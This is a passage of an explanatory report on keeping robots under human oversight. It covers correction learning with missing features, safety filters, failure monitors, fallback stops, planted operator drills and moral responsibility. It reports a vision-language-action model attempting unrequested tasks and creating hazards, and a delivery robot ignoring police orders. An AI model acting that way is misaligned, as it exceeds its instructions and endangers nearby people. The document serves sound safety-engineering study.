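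- Liu and colleagues' monitor works out what counts as completion from the instruction and the first images. If the instruction leaves something out, a run that ignores it may count as a success and become an example for the next policy. Zero interventions would then mean only that the robot no longer needed help to finish.
- The labels that Amin and colleagues use could carry more information, since a person can mark a finished run as a failure because the robot came too close to somebody. But the label doesn't give the reason, so the software would need many such runs to work it out.

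Engineers also have to decide whether to train on the parts of a run that the operator did not correct. HG-DAgger discards them. *Pixel-UMI* (2026), which has robots fold boxes and hang up jackets, sets up a comparison between keeping and discarding them. Keeping them gives the policy more examples, but it counts the lack of a correction as approval, even if the operator was looking elsewhere.

Some corrections are bad. The operator in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) managed a precise insertion only about 40% of the time at the default setting for how far the robot moves relative to the operator's hand, and did better at a lower setting. A failed correction is a bigger loss than a failed demonstration, because the operator can't reliably recreate the robot's mistake and try again. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality for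 similar reasons, and cites a finding that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the robot jerk and perform worse afterwards.

### A push that the robot can't explain

Even a skilful correction fails if the robot has no way to represent the reason for it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that carries cups. A person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry the cups closer to the table. The robot learns from pushes by adjusting the weights in a cost function, which works like a reward function except that lower scores are better. But the function's features don't include distance to the table, so no set of weights matches what the person wants.

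The usual learning rule assumes that every push is about a feature on the list:

new weight = old weight − step size × (feature total after the push − feature total before)

In an example with invented numbers, a robot's only feature is closeness to a laptop, which carries a penalty. A person pushes the arm 10 units down and, because the push is a little crooked, 4 units towards the laptop. The closeness total rises by 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the penalty weight falls by 0.4, and the robot carries the next cup of coffee nearer the laptop. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the reverse example, in which a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has a feature for the table but none for people, so it learns to move closer to the table.

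Their remedy is for the robot to estimate how well any of its possible goals explains the push. It works out the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person's push was much bigger, most of their effort went into something that the features don't cover. Leaving out constants, the formula is:

confidence = 1 ÷ (size of the push² − size of the smallest push²)

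The crooked push has a squared size of 10² + 4² = 116. A push of 4 units straight towards the laptop, with a squared size of 16, would have changed the closeness total just as much, so the confidence is 1 ÷ (116 − 16) = 0.01. If the person had pushed 10 units towards the laptop and accidentally 1 unit down, the confidence would have been 1 ÷ (101 − 100) = 1.

To learn which confidence values count as low, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people and compared cases where the relevant feature was on the robot's list with cases where it was missing. The robot uses this comparison to convert its confidence into a probability that its features explain the push, then scales the change in the weight roughly by that probability. If the probability is 5%, the laptop penalty falls by about 0.02 instead of 0.4. Milli and colleagues' check for missing features needed about ten orders, while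 this one needs only one push.

In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each person used both learning rules without knowing how they worked. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious rule kept its path significantly closer to the ideal one (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two rules did not differ measurably (p = 0.9991).

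Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046). But they did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). This fits the method, which prevents a push from damaging the correct parts of the goal but does not add the missing part, so the person has to push again the next time.

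The robot can also be confident for the wrong reason. When people guided the arm by hand and kept the cup away from their bodies, some of their paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop. The robot had no feature for bodies, so it became confident that these people were protecting the laptop. This confidence fell when other people's paths ignored the laptop. A delivery robot could make the same mistake if its operator always steered it around the school along a smoother pavement. It might learn to prefer smooth pavements and then go back to the school gate once the council resurfaced the pavement there.

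Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could ask the person what they meant or discard the correction. Discarding it is reasonable if the person bumped the arm by accident. But a supervised robot near the public would lose the best evidence that its goal is incomplete by discarding it. Such a robot would be safer if it obeyed the correction, left its weights unchanged and reported the event to someone who can change the list of features.

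Policies that learn directly from recordings have no such list, but they are similarly limited by what they can sense. The policy in Kelly and colleagues' car received only the car's position, heading and speed, and its distances from the lane edges and the nearest car ahead in each lane. If the expert had swerved to avoid a child, the recording would have included the swerve but not the child, and training on it could have taught the car to swerve on an empty road.

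An engineer would have to add the missing input, and one correction is too little data to identify it. The operator usually knows what is missing, though, and could explain it in a few words, such as "too close to the children", if the software recorded a reason along with the takeover.

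## Which designs make supervision effective?

Even after an operator has explained that the robot drives too close to the children, the robot keeps taking the route past the school until the engineers correct it. How much harm it does in the meantime depends partly on the design of the whole system. A good design gives the operator fewer mistakes to catch or more time to catch them. No single design helps with every step between noticing a harm and preventing it, so a company usually needs several.

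### Limiting where and how the robot works

The simplest design is a narrow operating domain, which limits the robot to streets and tasks that its makers have tested. The robot then meets fewer unforeseen conditions, and its operator can learn the area well enough to know where things go wrong.

For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, the domain has to cover wording and tasks as well as places. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, tested four vision-language-action models on ten simulated kitchen tasks. All four completed every task when given the original instructions. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, success fell to between 48% and 92%, depending on the model. They then made 87 new instructions by combining familiar verbs with objects already in the kitchen. Of these, 24 were feasible, and none of the models completed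 any of them.

The models did not stay still, either. One, OpenVLA, carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training in 43 of the 87 runs. In 13 runs it created a hazard nobody had asked for, such as tipping over a wine bottle or leaving the stove on. A company that approved this robot for "kitchen tasks" would be approving it for far more than it had tested. Limiting approval to a list of tested instructions would be safer, and the operator would know what the robot was supposed to be doing.

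Barring a robot from part of its domain can also protect people from a wrong goal before anyone corrects that goal. If the map closes the street outside the school to the delivery robot, the robot takes the detour even though its score still leaves out the children. But somebody has to know that the street is a problem, and the robot has to recognise the edge of its domain. Waymo's cars failed to do this when they drove into closed freeway lanes.

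### Approving what nobody can undo

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, objects to having an operator approve every action, because slowing a machine to human speed often removes the reason for using it. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 600 movements an hour and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving them all would take five hours for every hour of operation. If only one movement in 100 is irreversible, such as dropping a load down a chute, approving just those would take three minutes an hour, and one operator could serve up to 20 robots. The operator can have a veto over the other movements.

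When a robot must ask for approval before acting, the operator can take as long as they need to decide and doesn't have to spot the action themselves. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate layer of software that checks each proposed action against written rules, asks for approval of risky ones, monitors the action as it happens and lets a person take over. The rules can vary by place, so an action that is acceptable in simulation can require approval in a room with people. The paper reports that the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions in 1,000 simulated trials.

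Checks made before a robot acts can't catch problems that arise during the action. When conditions changed partway through, robots without a layer that also monitored actions in progress always continued unsafely, while robots with it did so 22.2% of the time. Simpler systems that only screened actions beforehand blocked unauthorised ones about as well as the layer did, but detected none of the violations that developed later.

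Someone also has to list which actions are irreversible and therefore need a person's approval. Cruise's engineers might have left a slow pullover to the kerb off that list, although it was the movement that most needed approval. An approver can also say yes out of habit, or give the wrong answer, as Waymo's assistant did in Austin.

### Showing the plan in time

A veto is useful only if the operator can see an action coming. For the delivery robot, the operator needs about 2.9 seconds to respond and bring it to a stop, plus time to understand what the screen shows. A display of the robot's planned movement for the next ten seconds, about 17 m of pavement, would leave several seconds to think.

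Many newer robots don't plan that far ahead, or don't keep to the plan. In the tests by Darwish and colleagues, one model chose one movement at a time, ten times a second. Another, π0.5, planned five seconds ahead but carried out only the first second before planning again. If an operator took 2.5 seconds to object to part of that plan, the model would already have replaced it twice.

The operator can judge a route or a destination much earlier than a movement. If the delivery robot draws its route on a map before leaving the depot, the operator has minutes to notice that it passes a school as lessons end. This is one of the few designs that can expose a wrong goal before it causes any harm, because the operator judges the plan by its likely results. It works only if the map shows the school, not just distances and grass. If the robot changes its route on the way, it could slow down until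 the operator has had time to read the new one.

### A filter between the robot and its motors

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

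The instructor noticed the danger, understood it and gave the right order in time, but the pilot couldn't obey. The automatic system didn't depend on the pilot's response. It is an example of a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action against fixed limits and overrides it if necessary.

A common way to build one is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantees, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. For the delivery robot, the complex controller could be a neural network that steers through pedestrians, and the simple one could just brake.

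The decision module checks whether the robot would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more short interval and the simple one then took over for good. If so, the complex controller keeps control. Otherwise, the simple one takes over immediately. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains why this is enough. The robot starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe, and each check either confirms that this will still be true after the next interval or hands over control while it is true now. So the simple controller can always keep the robot safe, provided that it and the decision module run correctly.

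The difficult part is working out which states are safe. A state is safe only if the robot can still stop in time to avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed but is certain to.

Take a delivery robot that is driving straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by a metres per second squared. It needs v² ÷ 2a metres to stop, so the margin that it has left is:

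h = d − v² ÷ (2a)

The safe set is every combination of distance and speed for which h is zero or more. A robot that is moving at 1.7 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.72 m to stop. If it is 3 m from the wall, h is 3 − 0.72 = 2.28 m.

Suppose the decision module checks ten times a second, and the neural network commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. Before the next check, the robot would travel 0.175 m and reach 1.8 metres per second. It would then need another 0.81 m to stop. So as soon as the wall is less than 0.985 m away, the simple controller takes over and brakes as hard as it can.

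Another kind of filter, based on what engineers call a control barrier function, intervenes earlier and more gently. It requires the margin to shrink no faster than a set fraction of what is left:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

This is the barrier condition. A larger α lets the robot use up its margin faster. In the example, the robot's movement shortens the distance by v every second, and accelerating at u lengthens the stopping distance by v × u ÷ a every second. The condition becomes:

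−v − v × u ÷ a ≥ −α × h

u ≤ a × (α × h ÷ v − 1)

The table gives the greatest acceleration the filter allows at each distance, assuming α is 1 per second and the robot is still travelling at 1.7 metres per second.

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Greatest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4.28 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2.28 m | 0.7 m/s² |
| 2.42 m | 1.70 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1.28 m | −0.5 m/s² (gentle braking) |
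| 1 m | 0.28 m | −1.7 m/s² |
| 0.72 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² (full braking) |

If the neural network's command is below the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the command is above the limit, the filter replaces it with the limit. With several joints or directions, software searches for the smallest change to the command that satisfies the condition.

These formulas use only distance, speed and brakes, not the robot's goal, so the filter stops a robot at the same point whether it is rushing to collect dirt or deliver lunch. For the same reason, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't get harder as the complex controller gets more complicated, and engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller, for example by retraining a neural network. The filter also doesn't depend on the operator's reaction time. It can act in the last 0.72 m, while an operator on foot would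 have had to start responding about 5 m from the wall.

### Filters on learned robots

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a barrier filter on a robot arm controlled by π0.5. Depth cameras map the space around the arm, and software calculates a function, used as h, that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. The software then checks points all over the arm and anything it is holding, and adjusts the joint speeds as little as possible to make every point satisfy the barrier condition.

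In simulation, the arm avoided collisions in 23.1% of runs without the filter and 91.2% with it, and it completed more tasks with the filter. The filter later ran on a physical arm while people reached into the arm's workspace. The proof requires the cameras to give a safe estimate of how far each obstacle extends, which may be one reason the arm still collided in 8.8% of simulated runs with the filter.

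Other work extends the Simplex architecture to learned controllers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check safety while the system runs instead of proving in advance that the backup controller is safe, so even the backup can be a neural network. In a case study, this provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into a system that steers a robot along a path. The Simplex architecture kept the system safe, including when the complex controller had learned by copying recordings.

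Jäger and colleagues also describe a drawback of each approach. A filter that keeps adjusting commands can make the robot chatter, switching rapidly back and forth, while Simplex hands over too early if engineers can prove only a small set of states safe. In the braking example, engineers worried about wet leaves might assume the robot can decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared. It then needs 1.45 m to stop, and may refuse gaps it could easily have managed. If they assume 2 and the leaves reduce it to 1, the robot brakes 0.72 m from the wall and hits it at 1.2 metres per second.

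### What the limits leave out

A collision filter would not have intervened with the robot on the curb ramp in Pittsburgh, because the robot was standing still and its margin was therefore just its distance from the nearest obstacle. Such a filter would also let the delivery robot squeeze through the children at the school gate as long as it touched none of them. The filter protects people only from harms that someone wrote as limits, and the designer who left children out of the score may leave them out of the limits too.

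A limit is still easier to get right than a score. To write a rule that the robot must stay 1.5 m from people, the designer has to choose only a distance, not a penalty to weigh against the length of a detour. But the rule does not correct the goal. The robot still scores the school route highest, so it may drive up to the crowd every afternoon and get stuck there until the operator sends it another way.

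Some limits depend on what objects are as well as how close they are. For example, a rule might forbid an arm to carry a full cup over a laptop. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work that uses barrier filters to enforce limits of this kind. The software must recognise the cup and the laptop, which is harder than detecting that something is in the way. A filter that uses the same cameras and classifier as the robot may also fail whenever the robot does. When the Cruise robotaxi could detect only the woman's raised leg, a filter relying on the same sensors would have had little more information.

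Manheim suggests that people adjust the limits. Some limits come with a proof, such as a rule that a car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop even if that one brakes as hard as it can. Others are crude, like the rules that halt a stock market after a large price movement. In his proposal, which lies between the two, software and people watch for changes in the situation and reset the limits at human speed, while the machine acts freely inside them. For example, when lessons end, an operator could take a minute to increase the minimum distance between people and every nearby robot to 3 m. Manheim knew of no working system of this kind in 2018.

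### Checks on robots that follow instructions

A filter can't detect that a robot is opening the wrong drawer, so researchers have built monitors that track a vision-language-action model at work and stop it when it seems to be failing. Darwish and colleagues' monitor measures how much the robot's next movement is influenced by the objects in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the gripper and the rest of the camera image. It then compares this pattern over time with a successful run of the same task, allowing for differences in speed. If the pattern stays outside the normal range for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot.

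The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, aiming to stop no more than 5% of them by mistake. They tested it on the reworded instructions, allowing up to 20 seconds per attempt.

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Typical time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
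| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

Most of the failures the monitor didn't catch were runs in which the model attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. The monitor can't stop anything in the first five seconds, because it waits two seconds for the model to settle and then needs three seconds of evidence. That is soon enough to stop an arm from putting the wrong object in a drawer, but much too late if somebody's hand is in the way. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes this as a general problem, because the delay while a monitor diagnoses a fault can lead to the collision it was meant to prevent.

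The monitor could also miss a wrong goal because it treats successful runs as normal. If the task's definition of success doesn't account for people, the monitor's comparison won't either.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that stops a robot arm if its camera feed freezes while the arm keeps moving. An operator watching the same feed might think the robot had stopped. The software checks whether the image changes as it should given the arm's movements. In all 2,000 simulated runs with a frozen feed, it brought the arm to a controlled stop, after an average of two further movements. Without the stopping procedure, the arm made about 259. The software does not guarantee that the arm avoids collisions while stopping.

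Stopping too often has a price as well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out how many false alarms are worth tolerating if every alarm stops the robot and starts the task again. They assumed that a typical successful attempt takes up time worth a tenth of a reset. In one of their tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. A perfect monitor would stop those at once and save about 0.23 resets each. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded loses about 1.24 resets, for the reset itself and for doing the task again. If f is the share of good attempts that the monitor stops, the two balance when:

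0.137 × 0.23 = 0.863 × f × 1.24

This gives f ≈ 0.029, so even a perfect monitor is worth using only if it stops no more than about 3% of good attempts. Across the two main tests, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. For a real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, the limit in the same test was 1.0%, but the monitor stopped 7.25% of good attempts.

Their model counts only time and resets, not damage or injury. If each failure that wasn't stopped also caused damage equivalent to one reset, the same method implies that a perfect monitor could stop up to about 14% of good attempts and still be worth using. The limit would be higher still when failures can hurt people. A monitor that isn't worth having on a robot that sorts blocks may therefore be worth having on one that works next to people, unless its false alarms lead the operator to ignore it.

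The value of an alarm also depends on what the operator can do about it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of the simulation at many points in each failed run and restarted it from there. Letting the robot carry on would probably have worked from at least one of these points in only 14 of 66 failures. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also pause, let go of the object and back off before trying again. In the other 32, probably neither option would have worked from any point.

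### When stopping is the danger

Most of these designs end by stopping the robot. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Once triggered, a fallback that reaches this condition without an operator replaces every step that depends on a person, so it protects people even when nobody answers or the network fails.

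*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) proposes that remote operators should take an automated vehicle only where it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a dedicated system. Suppose an operator is guiding a car through a construction site it isn't approved to drive through, and the connection fails. The operator can no longer control the car, and the car's own software is in a place it wasn't designed for. If the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, the company doesn't have to prove that the network never fails, which is almost impossible.

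The stop can cause a crash. Suppose a car at 30 mph loses its connection and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with another car one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, the second car hits the first at about 22 mph. If the first car slows at 2 metres per second squared instead and the second driver responds in the same way, the 13 m gap shrinks by only about 3 m, but the first car needs 45 m to stop and must detect whether the road ahead is clear. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated braking in a straight line on a city street and concluded that it could be unsafe as a fallback. They argue that a vehicle that stops without checking its surroundings hasn't really minimised the risk.

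Humanoid robots have a similar problem, because one that tries to stop upright while running may fall worse than one that goes down in a controlled way. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained one program to stop a simulated humanoid and another to predict whether the stop will work. If the predicted chance of success is low, the robot dampens its joints and goes down. From 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, the stop succeeded 96.4% of the time. The success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, but stopping became unreliable somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second.

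The robot tries to stop only if both of its estimates have been favourable at every recent check. The stops this rule approved worked 99.78% of the time, and it approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed. If both figures come from the same trials, the rule also rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. Such a robot may therefore fall after an operator presses the button, even though it could have stayed upright.

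A robot can stop smoothly but in the wrong place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that caused trouble by stopping. About ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, one stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and delayed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the robotaxi away. The collection includes only reported cases, so it can't show how often this happens.

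Tandon and colleagues trace these cases to an assumption that the people around a stopped vehicle can adapt to it, which a fire engine in a narrow street can't do. They want vehicles to recognise police officers and follow gestures and spoken instructions. Until vehicles do this well, a car that stops as a fallback needs a suitable place to do so, such as a side street it has kept within reach, and someone nearby who can move it.

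### Who may stop the robot and who may start it

A wrong stop usually does less damage than a wrong start, so it makes sense to require less evidence for stopping. In a design with asymmetric authority, anyone, including a passer-by, can stop the robot, but permission to move requires stronger evidence. Letting anyone stop the robot helps because the people at risk are often the first to notice the danger. The robot can also obey a stop command without having to decide whether the person was right.

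In the earlier calculation for the Austin school bus, one assistant's "No" still left a 28% chance that the bus was loading. A second "No" from an equally reliable assistant would cut that to about 0.8%, but only if the two assistants make their mistakes independently. If a passing car hides the stop arm from the only camera, both will probably be wrong. A view from another angle, or seeing the bus drive away, would be better evidence.

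Some safety filters have a similar asymmetry. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish filters that return control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set from "latched" filters, which keep control until a specified release condition is met. A latched stop prevents a robot from moving again just because its sensors have lost track of the person in front of it.

The case for letting the public stop robots rests mostly on incidents such as the one in Arizona, where DoorDash's robot ignored police officers who told it to turn back. But people could stop robots as a prank, and a robot that obeys every passer-by might make little progress. Stopping also would not have helped Emily Ackerman, who needed the robot on the ramp to move. A better button for the public might make the robot back out of the way at walking pace, with the safety filter still running.

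### Fewer operators as the evidence allows

Companies usually begin with one or two people per robot and reduce the number later, as Uber did. In a staged release, the company sets the required performance in advance and removes operators only after the robots reach it.

If a robot completes n independent runs without causing harm, its true rate of harm is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the delivery robot harms somebody less than once in 10,000 runs, the company needs about 30,000 runs, all without harm. A fleet making 2,000 runs a day would take about two weeks to complete them.

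However, the average can obscure the risk in rare situations such as crowds. If one run in 200 meets a crowd, the same fleet makes ten crowded runs a day. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 of those causes harm takes 3,000 crowded runs, or 300 days. Staging crowds would be quicker. The count should probably restart after a major software update, since the new version may behave differently.

Runs that ended well because the operator stepped in should be counted separately from other safe runs. When a handler pulls a robot off a curb ramp, nobody gets hurt, but the run is evidence against removing the handler. The company can estimate what would have happened without the handler by rebuilding the scene in simulation and letting the robot continue, much as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did with their saved states. Counting incidents is impractical for extremely rare harms. Commercial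 aviation requires some failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing that by counting would take about three billion hours without such a failure. This is a strong reason to guard against the rarest and worst harms with a filter that engineers can prove safe.

The company also has to measure how reliably operators notice visible signs that a robot has the wrong goal. These signs are too rare to keep operators in practice or to show how many they miss, but planted test events can do both. The company might insert a recorded scene into a remote operator's video, or have staff act one out on a pavement, and note whether the operator steps in and how quickly.

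A small number of planted events is enough to find a serious weakness. An operator who catches 70% of them would catch about 14 out of 20, while one who catches 12% would catch only two or three. A precise estimate takes more events. If operators catch 80 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%. The tests should include more than alarms and sudden swerves. Some should show a robot driving smoothly, with every indicator normal, towards a result that no reasonable person would want.

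If the planted scenes in a drill look slightly different from real ones, operators learn to tell them apart. If drills are much more common than real events, operators may assume that a real event is a test, so the right response has to be the same in both cases. Operators who lose pay for every miss may stop robots at the slightest doubt, so the company should measure unnecessary stops as well.

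### The designs against the causes of harm

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a filter and an operator each miss 10% of harms, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of harms get past both. But both will miss every harm from a hazard that the company left out of the filter's limits and the operator's checklist.

| Design | Wrong goal | Right goal carried out badly | Unforeseen condition |
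|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted operating domain | Helps if the company closes the places where the goal fails | Helps, because tests can cover more of the domain | Makes such conditions rarer |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Helps if the action is on the list and the approver judges the result | Catches bad plans but not slips during the movement | Helps if the approver can see what is unusual |
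| Early display of the plan | Can expose the error before any harm | Helps little with slips | Helps if the display includes the condition |
| Independent safety filter | Blocks only harms that break a written limit | Strong against collisions if sensors and brakes work as assumed | Strong unless the condition breaks those assumptions |
| Monitor for instruction-following robots | Little help, because its examples of success share the goal | Stopped 87–100% of failures in one simulated test, after several seconds | Can detect some, such as a frozen camera |
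| Fallback without an operator | No help until something triggers it | Limits harm after a detected fault | Limits harm, but may stop in a bad place |
| Anyone can stop the robot | Strong for slow robots, because people nearby see the result | Helps if there is time to react | Helps if there is time to react |
| Staged release | Finds errors that operators or bystanders report | Measures common faults well | Weak for rare conditions |
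| Drills and planted events | Help only if some tests look normal | Help with practice and measurement | Help if the tests vary |

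## Does naming a responsible person make a robot safer?

A company can adopt all of these designs without deciding who will be responsible if they fail. It can also name a responsible person without giving that person a useful view of the robot or a way to stop it.

After a robot hurts someone, people usually want to know who could have prevented the harm, who should answer for it, and who pays. These may be three different parties. If the delivery robot injures a child at the school gate, the engineer who left people out of its score could have prevented the injury. The company may have named a shift supervisor as the person responsible, and an insurer may pay the family.

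### What the usual argument proves

The common case for putting a person in charge of a robot goes like this:

1. When a robot harms somebody, someone must answer for it.
2. A robot can't answer for anything.
3. So a person must answer.
4. So every robot must have a person in charge.

"In charge" can mean that a person will take the blame or that a person can control the robot. The first three steps of the argument support only the first meaning, but people who hear the conclusion often take it to mean that someone can control the robot, and feel safer.

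Appointing a supervisor did not give her any control over the robot. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control, so she is fairly to blame for the child's injury only if she had some control over the robot.

Suppose the delivery company names a supervisor for 40 robots, and the server that carries her stop commands has been down since Monday. The last link in her chance of preventing a harm is now zero, so the whole product is zero, however alert she is:

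0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0 = 0

If a robot injures a child on Wednesday, the company can give the police her name at once.

Suppose a crossing guard at the school stands a few metres from the robot's route. The delivery company has never heard of him, but the robot stops for anyone who presses its button. If he is at the gate on 60% of the afternoons when the robot comes past, and stops nine out of ten close passes on those days, he prevents 54% of close passes overall. Nobody could fairly blame him for the rest, because he never agreed to watch the robot.

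Giving the job to a particular person can make sure that somebody turns up. The guard might retire or spend the afternoon at another gate, and nobody would replace him. If the company hired him to watch the robot every day, he would prevent 90% of the close passes. But naming someone helps only if that person can do the job, and the supervisor could not do it with the server down.

### The responsibility gap

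Philosophers have mostly asked whether anyone can fairly be blamed for what a robot does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that a person can be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have real alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who meets those conditions. It lists what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

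This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold, because nobody can write a manual that describes how it will behave. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

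Matthias considers whether a human checker could close the responsibility gap. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote places with no experienced pathologist. A pathologist could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a clinic with a pathologist would not need the program. Matthias adds that a person can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that handles too many variables too quickly. He also describes a technician who operates a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and so has almost no control over it. If the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias says, we would blame nobody.

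For many robots the responsibility gap is narrower than this suggests. A delivery robot whose software stopped learning before it left the factory will behave the same way at the school gate every day, and its makers could have found out how by testing it in a crowd. Cruise's engineers wrote the rule that made the robotaxi pull over with a woman underneath it. These designers could have known what their machines would do, which is most of what Matthias requires for holding them responsible.

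The makers of a learning machine know that it will make some mistakes. Matthias replies that a statistic, such as the share of elevators that run close to their best performance, does not guarantee how any particular elevator will perform. This is a good reason not to blame an engineer when one elevator makes an executive miss a meeting, but a poor excuse for releasing a robot that injures people at a rate the maker could have estimated. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such machines without a proper warning.

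Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes the problem harder by moving it to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He then looks for someone to put on trial:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict or control its choices.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by launching it, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less its choices are his.
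- The machine can't be punished, because punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that we would take seriously.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't bear full responsibility themselves. He argues that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so using these weapons would be wrong.

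Sparrow reports that armies prefer to name the commanding officer as the responsible person. But he objects that the officer may be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem only in the short to medium term, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can attack the radio link. The person may also have less control than it appears. For example, a fighter pilot who fires at an icon makes the final decision, but relies on software to label the icon as hostile.

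In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply to Sparrow that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that responsibility comes second. Their dispute is about war, but it is also relevant to civilian robots. Suppose one delivery robot injures somebody once in 10,000 runs and has a named supervisor who can do nothing, while another injures somebody once in 100,000 runs and has no supervisor. Most parents would prefer to have the second robot outside their children's school. Sparrow's point still has force after an injury, because he thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. Naming a supervisor may meet part of that need without making anybody safer.

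### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control", often without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to turn the phrase into design requirements. They argue that being in the loop is not enough. A person whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on may take part in every decision without controlling any of them, because they lack the information or the options to do anything else.

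Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. One, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would have been different if those reasons or the facts had been different. They give the example of software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs very well. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

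The delivery robot fails the same test, because it takes the same route whether or not children are there. Naming a supervisor doesn't change this. The company has to change the robot or its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control on a road that keeps cyclists out.

Tracking does not guarantee a good goal. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage, the weapon may still track his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and treat meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour.

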